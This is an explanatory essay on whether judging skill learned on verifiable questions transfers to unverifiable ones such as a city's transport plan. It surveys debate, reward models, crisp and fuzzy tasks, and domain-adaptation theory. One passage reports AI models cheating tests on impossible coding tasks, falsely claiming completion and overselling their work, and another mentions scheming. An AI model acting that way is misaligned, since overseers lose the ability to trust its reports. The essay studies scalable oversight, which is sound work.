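# Whether judging skill learned on verifiable questions transfers to unverifiable ones

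## Judges, verifiable questions and unverifiable ones

In AI training, a judge is a person or model that decides which of two answers is better, or whether a single answer is correct. Developers then train the model that wrote the answers to give more answers like the ones the judge approved, so the judge's mistakes can pass into that model.

Training a judge requires examples with known verdicts. These are easy to find in mathematics, code and factual questions, because a developer can consult an answer key, run a test or look up the answer. They are scarce for judgement calls, plans that take years to play out and questions of value, where people would most like dependable oversight. Developers therefore train judges on verifiable questions and hope that the skill transfers to the rest. Researchers disagree about whether it will.

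Suppose a developer has trained a judge on a hundred thousand worked solutions to mathematics problems, each marked right or wrong. A city council then asks an AI system for a ten-year transport plan covering new tram lines, bridge repairs and the borrowing to pay for both. The system writes two drafts. The council wants to know which is better, and the developer wants to train the system further on the judge's verdict.

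### Where the judge sits

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons. The reward model then takes over as judge, scoring the far larger number of answers that the main model writes during training.

AI feedback also removes most of the people. A language model reads each answer and rates it, sometimes against a written list of principles, as in constitutional AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study of model judges on code and logic, points out that human labels are expensive, and that model ratings vary in quality and can become unreliable when someone tries to fool the model.

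Either way, the arrangement works only if a judge can look at an answer and tell how good it is. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks a person can demonstrate from tasks a person can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. It proposes debate for a third kind, where an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice unaided. Debate is a zero-sum game in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

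On the transport plan, one debater might defend the first draft. The other replies that the tunnel estimate leaves out the cost of moving the water mains. The first debater answers that a contingency line in the budget covers it. The judge then has one budget line to check instead of a thousand pages. This depends on Irving and his co-authors' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiment can show where it holds.

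Debate makes the judge's work easier, but it still needs a good judge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, compared debate to an amplifier that helps a strong judge reach conclusions beyond their unaided ability but increases a weak judge's biases. They suspected that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, though they offered this only as an intuition. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, have since given this concern a formal version, in which a few wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what the model learns.

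A judge may also be frozen, meaning it stops learning before other models start to train on its verdicts, or co-trained, meaning it keeps learning alongside them. A frozen judge is a fixed target whose weak spots the other models may find. A co-trained judge can adapt to new tricks, but only if somebody keeps supplying correct verdicts. Irving and colleagues froze the judge in their one experiment because training it alongside the debaters would assume knowledge of the truth during the debate, which debate is meant to make unnecessary. For the council's plan, nobody has a correct verdict to supply. The developer could keep training the judge on new mathematics questions while it scores transport plans, but then it would keep learning only about mathematics.

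### Four ways to lack an answer key

A question is verifiable when someone can score answers to it against ground truth with reasonable effort and expense. Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the judge. The score may come from a rule, a test, a proof checker or a reference answer. A question is unverifiable if no such score is available when the judge trains. Judgement calls are usually unverifiable because nobody knows the answer or because checking takes too much effort or money, long-horizon plans because the outcome comes too late, and questions of value because people dispute what "correct" means. The transport plan has all four problems.

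If transport economists have not settled whether a new tram line would bring trade to a district or only draw it away from the next one, no label exists for that question at any price. A reviewer or a judge can still weigh the arguments and reach a verdict, but nobody can check whether it is correct.

Whether the plan will stay within its budget is a clear-cut question, but the council won't have the answer for ten years, and the judge needs it this month. Completed plans from other cities would supply a few labels, but each reflects the prices and traffic of its own city and decade.

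Checking an answer can also take too much money, time or expertise. The council might hire a second engineering firm to price every bridge again, but a developer who needs verdicts on fifty thousand drafts cannot do the equivalent for each one. Irving and Askell give the examples of "design the best transit system", which may demand more computation than a person can manage, and a medical malpractice question, which can take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Checking can also be dangerous. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike (2024) mentioned the question of whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent, and said he would not want to settle it by running the actions and seeing what happens. Ordinary professional work also has many milder cases of answers that are hard to check. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post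 on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of software maintainers deciding whether they would accept a change that an AI system wrote, which takes the time of people who know the code.

Disputes over what counts as correct are the hardest to do anything about. Neither waiting nor a bigger budget for checking settles whether the tram should go to the poorest district or along the busiest corridor. Irving and Askell expect such disagreements to persist between people and between cultures even after everyone has the facts and time to reflect. They also observe that correctness can be local, since how much money a player ought to return in a trust game depends on what the players' own community expects. A judge could learn to predict how this city's residents would vote on the tram, and the council might find that useful, but the label would then record an opinion held in one place at one time.

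### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike (2024) drew a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adopts it and treats it as a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, so success can be checked and experts agree on it. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies.

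Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is difficult to write down the rule they use, and people can judge much ordinary writing reliably. Bowkis and colleagues therefore set apart what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Systematic flaws matter because averaging over many reviewers reduces random errors but leaves the errors they share in the training signal.

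Their own examples come from research into whether an AI system is safe. One is deciding how much a test on a stand-in system shows about the real one. Another is combining evidence whose errors are connected, as when ten papers each suggest that a system is safe but all rest on the same unproven assumption. The transport plan could easily have the same problem if ten consultants' reports favour the new line but all use the same population forecast. Other parts of the plan are crisp, such as whether the budget columns add up, or fuzzy but easy, such as whether the summary is readable. A judge trained on mathematics would find the budget columns familiar, but not much else in the plan.

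Fuzzy tasks and unverifiable questions overlap but are not the same. The question about staying within budget is crisp but still unverifiable today, while the question about the bus is fuzzy, yet a developer can buy labels for it cheaply. *Benchmarking Real Work* uses the term differently, calling a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily check whether the work met it. That definition would include many crisp questions. The paper adds that fuzzy tasks seldom get into benchmarks because they are hard to grade, so published scores are less informative about them than about other tasks.

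### Training where the labels are

To get around the shortage, developers first train the judge on labelled questions (the source domain) and then use it on unlabelled ones (the target domain). Transfer is the improvement in judging on the target domain that this training causes. If a judge assessed transport plans just as well before it was trained on mathematics, its skill with them is not transfer.

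The first stage, training judges on verifiable questions, is now routine. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) collected several answers to each question from a range of models, marked each answer correct or incorrect against the known solution, and paired correct answers with incorrect ones, so that each pair had an objectively right verdict. It trained models of different sizes to judge these pairs, then tested them on new answers to the training questions and on new questions. Even the second, harder test used the same kind of material as the training.

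The second stage developed in research on debate, and the 2018 paper contains a small version of it. The judge was an image classifier, trained on labelled examples to recognise a handwritten digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels and then frozen. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. This changed the evidence, because the pixels now came from parties with an interest in the verdict. The subject stayed the same, so the experiment did not test whether judging skill transfers from one domain to another.

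Irving and Askell gave the reasoning a year later. Debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, because anyone who had such a source would train on it directly. Without one, nobody can check whether a debate reached the right answer. They proposed starting in simple, verifiable domains, where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, and working up to complex questions that involve values. They listed "Does judge ability generalize across domains?" among the questions to investigate. If it does not, they wrote, one could have little confidence in a judge's verdicts on new questions, especially those with no independent source of truth.

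*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) describes the AI company Anthropic's research agenda, in which developers train the judge extensively on questions with known answers while training the debaters against it. The first task used reading-comprehension questions on long passages. The debaters had the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments, with a mark on each quotation showing whether a program had found it in the text. The team trained the judge and debaters together on 1,586 questions and held back 500 of the same type.

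The team proposed a more telling experiment as a next step. After training on a collection of tasks, they would freeze the judge, continue training only the debaters on a new task, and see whether the judge came to give reliably good answers there. In the slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman presents the same agenda with a human judge who gets feedback on correctness "in a training domain", and also names cross-domain transfer as a next step.

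The new task in that plan also has known answers, because otherwise the team could not tell whether the judge was right. In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to assess directly, and have some form of ground truth. He added that the difficulty is meeting all three conditions at once. As compromises, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that a specialist can judge and a layperson cannot, or finished research projects too recent for the model to have read about. These resemble the costly question and the late question, except that the researcher already has the answer. It is hard to see what could provide a similar test for disputes over values.

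The same paper calls the easier task used in training the training proxy, and the task one cares about the true task. In its example, a model learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be able to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Those two tasks are much closer to each other than mathematics is to trams.

### Harder, elsewhere, or different in kind

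The distance from mathematics to the council's plan has three components, and a study can vary one while leaving the others alone.

In transfer across difficulty, the subject and type of question stay the same but the questions get harder. For example, a judge trained on school algebra might score olympiad proofs, which also have right and wrong answers. Overseers care about this because they expect models to produce work too difficult for people to label. In the council's case, the plan is longer and more intricate than any problem in the training set.

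In transfer across subjects, a judge trained in one field, such as mathematics, moves to another that has its own answer key, such as chemistry or contract law. Irving and Askell cite evidence that expertise often fails to carry over between fields, but they think the ability to evaluate an argument might carry over even where knowledge does not. For example, a judge who knows nothing about bridges could still notice that a conclusion about bridges does not follow from the figures given for it.

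What makes a verdict right changes when a judge moves from verifiable questions to unverifiable ones. One false step invalidates a mathematical proof, so a judge can do very well by looking for errors and rejecting any proof that contains one. But any ten-year city plan will contain errors, because its traffic forecast will be off, a contractor will fail, and interest rates will move. A competent reviewer asks which of these problems the city could absorb and which would leave it with a half-built bridge. A judge that still rejected anything with a mistake would reject both drafts of a plan, which wouldn't help the council choose between them.

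## The case for transfer and the case against it

Researchers who expect transfer rely on four premises. First, judging depends on a few general skills that are useful in any field. Second, a language model already has those skills before it is trained as a judge. Third, training on labelled questions gets the model to use them. Fourth, drawing those questions from many subjects discourages the model from learning tricks that work in only one. If all four hold, a judge trained on mathematics, code and chemistry should also become better at comparing a council's transport plans.

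Most of the published argument is about models that do tasks, such as writing or research, rather than models that judge the results. The premises are much the same for both, but evidence about one kind of model is only indirect evidence about the other, since a model may write good plans and still be poor at judging between two plans written by somebody else.

### The premises of the case for transfer

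A careful reviewer of the council's first draft would rely on several habits that don't require knowledge of trams. She might notice that daily ridership is 40,000 in one chapter and 55,000 in the revenue table. She would check whether the promised savings follow from the figures, and give no weight to the claim that the tunnel will "certainly" open on time if the draft gives no reason for it. She would also recognise that she isn't competent to assess the soil survey. Someone marking a proof needs all of these habits, so it is plausible that practice on proofs would strengthen them.

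These habits mainly help a judge find faults, though. They would let it throw out a careless draft, but a capable AI system will probably write two drafts whose figures agree and whose conclusions follow. The judge then has to weigh a cheap line that serves fewer people against an expensive one that might never open, and marking proofs gives no practice at that. Some of the habits could also do harm. A judge of proofs can ignore how confident the author sounds because it can check every step. It can't check a soil engineer's opinion that way, and the engineer's confidence may be the best evidence available.

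Knowledge of the subject matters too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, doubts that a giant team of average crowdworkers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the work into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it. He offers this as an intuition. A language model is better placed than a crowdworker because, before anyone trains it to judge, it has read a great deal of physics in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. That text also includes referee reports, audits, court rulings and online arguments, and a model can more easily predict how a referee report continues if it can find the mistake that the referee found. Carlsmith's impression is that the leading models are already decent at philosophy, where answers are especially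 hard to verify, and better at it than most smart undergraduates.

A pretrained model has also read many bad judgements and learned to predict those. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through, although they had no good evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and the theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. A model that had read only the physics of 1880 would presumably have learned to approve of papers about the aether. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could test it, and Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify and correction works less well. The judging skills that models absorb from people are therefore likely to be best in fields where people got clear feedback, which are mostly the fields that already have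 answer keys.

If a pretrained model already has the skills to judge well, training needs to change fairly little. The model can imitate a careful referee or a careless one, and some labelled proofs might be enough to make it imitate the careful one consistently, even when it judges transport plans. If the model has to learn judging from the labels, it will learn whatever is sufficient to get those labels right, and there is much less reason to expect it to get better at judging transport plans.

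Anthropic's experience in 2025 is some evidence against easy transfer. Jan Leike works there on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that "we haven't really made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks". His team had focused on these tasks for a good part of the year in its research on scalable oversight, which covers methods such as debate that help people supervise work they cannot easily check. He said the team did not really know why progress was limited. Their best guess was that reasoning doesn't help with the particular fuzzy tasks for which labels exist, in which case techniques that improve reasoning would bring no gain there.

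The post contains no figures on this, and the guess could mean two things. Judging fuzzy work may depend more on quick impressions than on reasoning, in which case skill at checking steps would not help much however well it transferred. Or this may be true only of the fuzzy tasks that have labels. It is easy to collect labels for which of two paragraphs people prefer, because a reader can decide at a glance, but nobody has labels for which of two transport plans would have turned out better, because judging that takes weeks of thought. If so, we can learn little from the disappointing results about the tasks that overseers care about most.

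Carlsmith has a more mundane reason for doubt. AI systems are generally much better at tasks developers have worked on specifically, for example by building the right tools and user interfaces and fixing problems that come up in training for them. He thinks this applies to drawing out skills a model already has as well as to teaching new ones.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, defends the premise about breadth. In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared today's reinforcement learning to the early history of language models. As he remembers it, GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of literary text, and its gains there did not carry over well to other kinds of text. Generalisation appeared only with GPT-2, which trained on a wide scrape of the internet. He recalled that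 a model given a list of house prices and floor areas would carry out a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem. He said reinforcement learning began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, and he expects generalisation to increase in the same way.

A judge trained only on competition mathematics might learn that the right solution usually ends in a tidy whole number. That pattern doesn't help with contract law or code, so a judge trained on all three has to find a better way to tell which answers are right. *Broadening the training set for alignment* makes a similar proposal for ethical judgement, which is to include more types of decision in the training set and more contexts in which they occur. It calls broader training a classic and obvious way to improve generalisation in neural networks.

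But breadth only removes tricks that fail somewhere in the training set. If every subject in the set has an answer key, a trick that works wherever there is an answer key will survive, however many subjects the set covers. The comparison with GPT-2 is weakest here, because a wide scrape of the internet contains some of nearly every kind of text on which researchers might later test a model, while a collection of verifiable questions contains no unverifiable ones. Amodei does list subjective rewards from human feedback alongside the objective rewards from mathematics and code, so the training he describes is broader than that. Mixing the two kinds of reward also makes it harder to know which part of the training produced any transfer.

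### Amodei's claim and the AI Security Institute's reply

In the same interview, Amodei was very confident about tasks that someone can verify, and expected models to handle software engineering from end to end within one or two years. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned tasks that nobody can verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel suggested that this emphasis on verification meant Amodei did not believe that models generalise. Amodei disagreed and said, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't."

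He also described how he might be wrong. Models would learn to do all the verifiable things, and many of these would generalise, but "we don't fully color in the other side of the box". So his claim was about how much skill transfers. He gave no measurements in that exchange and did not name any unverifiable task that had improved because of verifiable training. The council's plan is also much closer to the Mars mission he was unsure about than to the tasks models are already good at.

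Bowkis and colleagues replied in May 2026. They agree that models already perform well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but deny that this is evidence of transfer. People can judge ordinary writing reliably, so developers can train models on it directly, using human preferences or the models' own critiques. Bowkis and colleagues think this explains the good writing better than transfer from mathematics does. Such training does not help with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where the human preferences are themselves flawed.

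This is a good reason not to count improved writing as evidence of transfer. If a developer trains a model on mathematics and also on a million human preferences about prose, and the prose improves, nobody can tell how much the mathematics contributed. Finding out requires training a model on verifiable rewards alone, which researchers have done with small models. But showing that one piece of evidence for transfer is weak is not evidence against transfer. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that further training on largely verifiable tasks is unlikely to work for hard-to-supervise ones. That follows only if models got nearly all of their skill at fuzzy tasks from feedback on similar tasks, which the example of writing makes plausible but does not establish.

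They take more seriously the idea of deliberately training on an easier task as a proxy for the true one, and they break the case for it into three claims. The first is that the two tasks are tightly coupled, so that doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task. The second is that they remain coupled when the model moves from training to deployment. The third is that the model's performance also holds up in deployment.

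Suppose the developer trained twenty judges and ranked them by their scores on mathematics. If the tasks are coupled, roughly the same ranking should hold for transport plans, and should still hold a year later, when a newer system writes the drafts. The judges would also need to judge well at that point, since their scores on mathematics and on plans could fall together without changing the ranking.

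Bowkis and colleagues are less concerned about the move to deployment, because promising techniques exist for it, such as continuing to train on deployment data. Continued training would help a judge of plans less, because nobody can label the new drafts. They worry more about coupling, partly because a proxy is hard to validate when the true task can't be scored. A proxy can also pass on the faults of whatever produced its labels. In their honesty example, the model gains little if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, and they describe the proxy in that case as "no better than your alignment evaluations".

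### Rules that agree on mathematics and disagree on plans

The case against transfer begins with the limited information in a label. For each pair of solutions, the judge learns which one was correct but not why, and many different rules would have led to the same verdicts. The table gives four rules that would nearly always pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem, and the result of applying each one to the council's two drafts.

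| Rule the judge might learn | Verdict on two solutions, one correct | Verdict on two transport plans |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an answer only if every step holds | The correct solution | Rejects both, because every forecast is uncertain |
| Prefer the answer with fewer detectable errors | The correct solution | The vaguer draft |
| Work out the answer and prefer the one that matches | The correct solution | The draft most like what the judge would have written |
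| Prefer what most experts would approve of | The correct solution | The more conventional draft |

A judge's preference for the vaguer draft could make a drafting system worse. Suppose one draft gives a price for each of nine bridges, while the other promises to "bring the bridges up to standard within available funds". A judge that counts errors will find several in the first draft and none in the second, so it will prefer the second. If the developer then trained the drafting system on this judge's verdicts, the system would learn to leave out the prices. Counting errors doesn't cause this problem in mathematics, because a vague solution never reaches an answer.

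Training on more mathematics would not help, since the rules agree on nearly all of it. Which rule a model learns depends on what it could do beforehand and on which rule is easiest to learn. People who expect transfer can reply that pretraining makes sensible rules easier to learn. A model that has read thousands of reviews may already have something like "is this a good answer?" ready to use, but would have to put together an error-counting rule. This is probably the most important disagreement between the two sides, and resolving it requires evidence about how models learn.

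For a strong model judging mathematics, the easiest rule may well be to solve the problem and compare final answers. Such a model could get a perfect score as a judge without ever assessing an argument. A transport plan has no final answer to check. The judge might have no basis for a verdict, or it might sketch its own plan and prefer whichever draft came closer, in which case its verdict would mostly reflect its own taste. If the same developer made the judge and the drafting system, they might well have similar tastes, and the council would not be getting an independent second opinion.

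Developers can make this rule less useful by choosing the training questions carefully. If a problem is too hard for the judge, or the judge can't see the main evidence, it can't solve the problem itself and has to weigh what others say. In Anthropic's 2023 debates, for example, the judge never read the long passages being debated. A developer could also pair two solutions that reach the same correct answer, only one of them by valid reasoning. These designs make solving and comparing less useful, but they do much less about the error-counting rule or the preference for whatever experts would approve of.

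### Which questions get answer keys

Verifiable questions are also an unusual sample of the questions people ask. They tend to be short and self-contained and to have one right answer, because these features make a question easy to score. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, or telling a joke (reproduced in Willison, 2024). A judge trained only where objective rewards are easy to obtain would have had no practice with these everyday requests.

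Safety narrows the sample further. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for his colleagues at the AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a patient a new drug shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die if it fails. A test in a petri dish is safe, but may not predict what the drug does in a person. Answer keys come mostly from questions whose answers somebody could safely find out, which leaves out many decisions where a mistake does great and permanent harm. Wrong verdicts on algebra problems all do about the same amount of harm, so training on algebra doesn't teach a judge which mistakes matter most, but the council needs its judge to notice the one borrowing clause that could bankrupt the city.

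Griffin also points out that some fuzzy tasks have consequences that can eventually be measured. It is hard to say whether a document on company culture is good, for example, but a company can measure its profits. A developer could use such measurements to train judges on tasks closer to the ones that matter, although profits depend on many other things and take time to appear. A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thought this option would favour some fields over others. The commenter argued that developers can ultimately measure AI capabilities by something like revenue, but can assess alignment only through human judgement, which may be faulty.

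Carlsmith sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them. In "number-go-up" fields, work succeeds if it improves a precise measurement. In normal science, where he includes physics, biology and mathematics, people rely on experiments or formal proof. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people can only think and argue about the work, and they don't see the answer in time, if ever. He thinks conceptual research has a much weaker record of agreement and clear progress than the sciences. Labels for training judges come mostly from number-go-up fields and mathematics, while a good part of the council's plan is closer to conceptual research.

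Even so, Carlsmith takes the possibility of transfer seriously. He writes that people may automate work they cannot evaluate well by training AI systems on precise measurements until the systems gain "general-purpose capabilities that transfer adequately to domains we can't evaluate so well". But he warns that the systems might have to be much more powerful and general before this works, which would raise the risk of scheming, where a system pretends to cooperate while working towards its own goals.

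He also describes two ways to shorten the distance. If people can evaluate physics problems at the two lowest difficulty levels but not the third, they can train a system on the first level, test it on the second, and treat the result as evidence about the third. This works only if the system is not deliberately misleading them, and it tests only transfer across difficulty. His other suggestion is more relevant to the council. Analytic philosophers disagree about the big questions, but they agree reasonably well on whether a paper is good or an objection is forceful, so their field could have labels for the quality of arguments even though it has none for conclusions. A judge trained on these labels would start much closer to the transport plan than one trained on algebra, though it would also learn any blind spots that philosophers share.

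Good behaviour, too, may fail to carry over from the tasks on which developers can check it. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), current systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on harder and larger tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that the developers published in April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures describe models doing tasks, not judging them, and impossible tasks are an extreme case. But they suggest that extensive training on checkable work has not produced a general habit of honest reporting, which a judge would need when assessing a soil survey it doesn't understand.

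### Errors that every copy makes

Even if training on verifiable questions made a judge's verdicts on plans better on average, its remaining mistakes could be more harmful than a human reviewer's, because every copy of the judge would make the same ones. This concern came up in an exchange under Leike's post. He had suggested several ways to cope if models turn out to be poor at fuzzy tasks such as research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. Developers could collect examples of good taste and train on them directly. They could also let models try many things, keep the interesting results, and have the models repeat those experiments to check them. Neither approach relies on transfer, since the first uses new labels and the second uses a large number of attempts. The second works where attempts are cheap, as they can be in a laboratory, but a council can't build dozens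 of tram lines to find the best one.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the AI Security Institute paper, replied in the comments that this underestimates the problem. He thinks people can trust science because different groups work independently, make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have especially good judgement. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, they would tend to make the same mistakes, with nobody independent to catch them. He also argued that fuzzy judgements can't be picked out and checked separately. A model writing new research software makes dozens of them along the way, such as which results to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to mention.

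Pfau thinks human writing currently connects verifiable work quite well to the fuzzier judgements around it. Mathematicians have written many proofs for other people to read, so a model that learns to prove theorems can also learn what a clear explanation of a proof looks like. As models go beyond what people can do, there will be less human writing of this kind to learn from, and people's stated preferences, which he calls "a much shakier training signal", will have more influence on how models handle fuzzy questions.

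Leike agreed that shared errors are a worry, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, and thought researchers could then find such errors and work around them. He thought most of the small judgement calls don't matter very much, but accepted that improving performance on fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest points in the plan to automate alignment research. He also argued that a system only has to match human researchers, so developers can collect examples from them and need little generalisation beyond human ability. Pfau replied that models might become good at research in ways people can't follow. A model that reads and produces far more research than any person could develop a sense of what is promising that it can't put into words, much as an experienced scientist does, and training it to match human verdicts might then make it worse.

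They disagree mainly about how long people will be able to supply labels for the target domain. If Leike is right, judging skill needs to transfer only a short distance, from work that experts have labelled to similar work they haven't. That would be reassuring for research, where experts are available and feedback is fairly quick. The council would benefit less, since no expert can label its plan correctly until the ten years are up. Pfau's worry about shared errors also applies fully to the developer's original idea of scoring fifty thousand drafts with one judge. Averaging the scores of fifty human reviewers would cancel out some of their prejudices, but averaging the scores of many copies of one model would not remove the errors they all share.

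### When the question is one of value

All of this assumes that a right verdict exists and is only hard to find. For some questions, such as whether the tram should go to the poorest district or along the busiest corridor, people dispute whether there is a right verdict at all. What it would mean for judging skill to transfer to such questions depends on what could make a verdict on them correct.

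Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If the tram question has an answer of this sort, it is rather like an unproved theorem. Transfer would then mean that training a judge on mathematics makes it pick the truly better route more often. Some transfer is plausible, because people often argue about morality by showing that a principle someone relies on in one case conflicts with what they say about another, and a judge that is good at spotting contradictions should be good at this. But spotting contradictions would not be enough, since a council that cared only about motorists could be perfectly consistent. Transfer would also be harder to test here than anywhere else, because there is nowhere to look up moral facts. A researcher could use cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as the wrongness of torturing someone for fun, but these are the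 easy, closed questions of ethics, and success on them would be little evidence that the judge can answer the tram question.

Alternatively, the right verdict might be the one that the people affected would reach if they had the relevant facts and plenty of time to think. Alignment researchers often discuss a version of this idea called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher writes that choosing between the CEV of the model Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be a close call. The comparison assumes that each CEV is definite enough to compare, although nobody knows how to work out either one.

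If idealised preferences make verdicts correct, transfer would mean getting better at predicting what this city's residents would think after reflection. Training on verifiable questions could help with part of this. Some residents may favour the busy corridor because they believe it would reduce pollution, and a judge that reasons well could work out that they would change their minds on seeing the forecast. But training on mathematics can't teach a judge what the residents care about, which takes evidence about them. Unlike moral facts, reflective preferences allow a rough test. A researcher could give a group of residents the facts and a week to discuss them, then compare their conclusions with the judge's predictions. However, a week of discussion falls far short of ideal reflection, and two groups that began with the same views might reach different conclusions, in which case there may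 be no single verdict to predict.

Carlsmith makes a related point about ethics in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He says that one thing philosophers do is analyse human concepts to clarify how they apply to cases people wouldn't normally consider. An AI system faces a similar task if it has to apply a concept such as fairness in circumstances its training didn't cover. He doesn't see this as structurally different from the other challenges he discusses, but he thinks it might be harder, especially if ethics is "specific-to-humans rather than objectively correct". In that case a judge could reason flawlessly and still reach the wrong answer, because there may be many consistent ways to extend the concept of fairness to a new case, and people would accept only some of them.

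Other philosophers think that what makes a decision correct is how people reach it. On this view, the right tram route is the one chosen through a process that everyone affected had good reason to accept, such as a vote after open hearings. Until then, there is no right answer for a judge to find. A judge could still check whether the council published the plan in time, whether every district had a hearing and whether officials counted the votes accurately. Someone can look up the answers to these questions, so judging skill from verifiable questions should transfer to them better than to most of the plan. But the judge couldn't replace the vote, even if it could predict the result exactly. If the council asked it which route was better, it ought to reply that the residents should decide, and training only on pairs with one objectively right verdict would not have taught it to give that reply.

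## What theory and testing can establish without labels

Whether a judge trained on mathematics will also judge transport plans well depends largely on which rule it learned, and the developer can't tell which from the judge's mathematics scores. But cities publish plenty of transport plans, and the developer can run the judge on as many of them as it likes, even though nobody can mark the verdicts. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when success on some examples carries over to others, describes fairly exactly how much a developer can work out from labelled proofs and unlabelled plans.

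### An upper limit on the judge's error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered problems such as a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then has to work for a new user. They proved an upper limit on the filter's error for the new user, and the same limit applies to a judge that picks between two answers. In their setting, a domain is a mix of questions together with the right verdict on each. Training picks one rule from a class, which is the set of all rules the model could learn. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the developer collects more unlabelled questions, every rule in the class obeys

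target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + joint error.

Target error is the share of target questions on which the rule gives the wrong verdict, and source error is the corresponding share of source questions.

Divergence measures how much the rate at which two rules in the class disagree can change from one domain to the other. For each pair of rules, the gap is the difference between the share of source questions on which their verdicts differ and the share of target questions on which they differ. If two rules disagree on 5% of mathematics problems and 45% of transport plans, for example, their gap is 40 percentage points. Half the divergence is the largest gap for any pair.

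Joint error is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. It shows whether one rule could do well in both domains. The judge may not have learned the rule that achieves this minimum.

The developer can estimate source error from labelled proofs. Unlabelled questions are enough to estimate divergence, because it compares rules with each other rather than with correct answers. Joint error includes the best rule's target error, so estimating it takes target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough labelled target data to measure joint error accurately would not need to borrow a rule from the source domain.

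Suppose that, of the four rules compared earlier, the class contains only the error-counting rule and the approval rule (prefer what most experts would approve of).

| | Mathematics (source) | Transport plans (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-counting rule gives the wrong verdict | 5% | 50% |
| Approval rule gives the wrong verdict | 5% | 20% |
| The two rules disagree | 5% | 45% |

Source error is 0.05 for both rules. Half the divergence is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. Source and target errors add up to 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 for the error-counting rule and 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 for the approval rule, so the joint error is the smaller total, 0.25. A judge trained on the mathematics therefore has a target error of at most 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.70. Tossing a coin between the two drafts would be wrong only half the time, so this limit doesn't show the council that the judge would do better than chance.

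If the judge learned the error-counting rule, then whenever it is wrong about a plan, either the approval rule is also wrong or the two rules disagree. The approval rule is wrong on 20% of plans, and the rules disagree on 45%, which is their 5% disagreement on mathematics plus the gap of 40 points. The judge's target error is therefore at most 20% + 45% = 65%. The proof then replaces the disagreement on mathematics with the sum of the two source errors, 5% + 5%, because two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. This raises the limit to 70%.

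In practice the developer would know the 5% figures and the 45% disagreement, but not the two target errors in the table. Adding only the two quantities it can measure gives 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. This leaves out the joint error, which nobody can measure. If the judge had learned the error-counting rule, 0.45 would be an underestimate, because the rule is wrong on 50% of plans.

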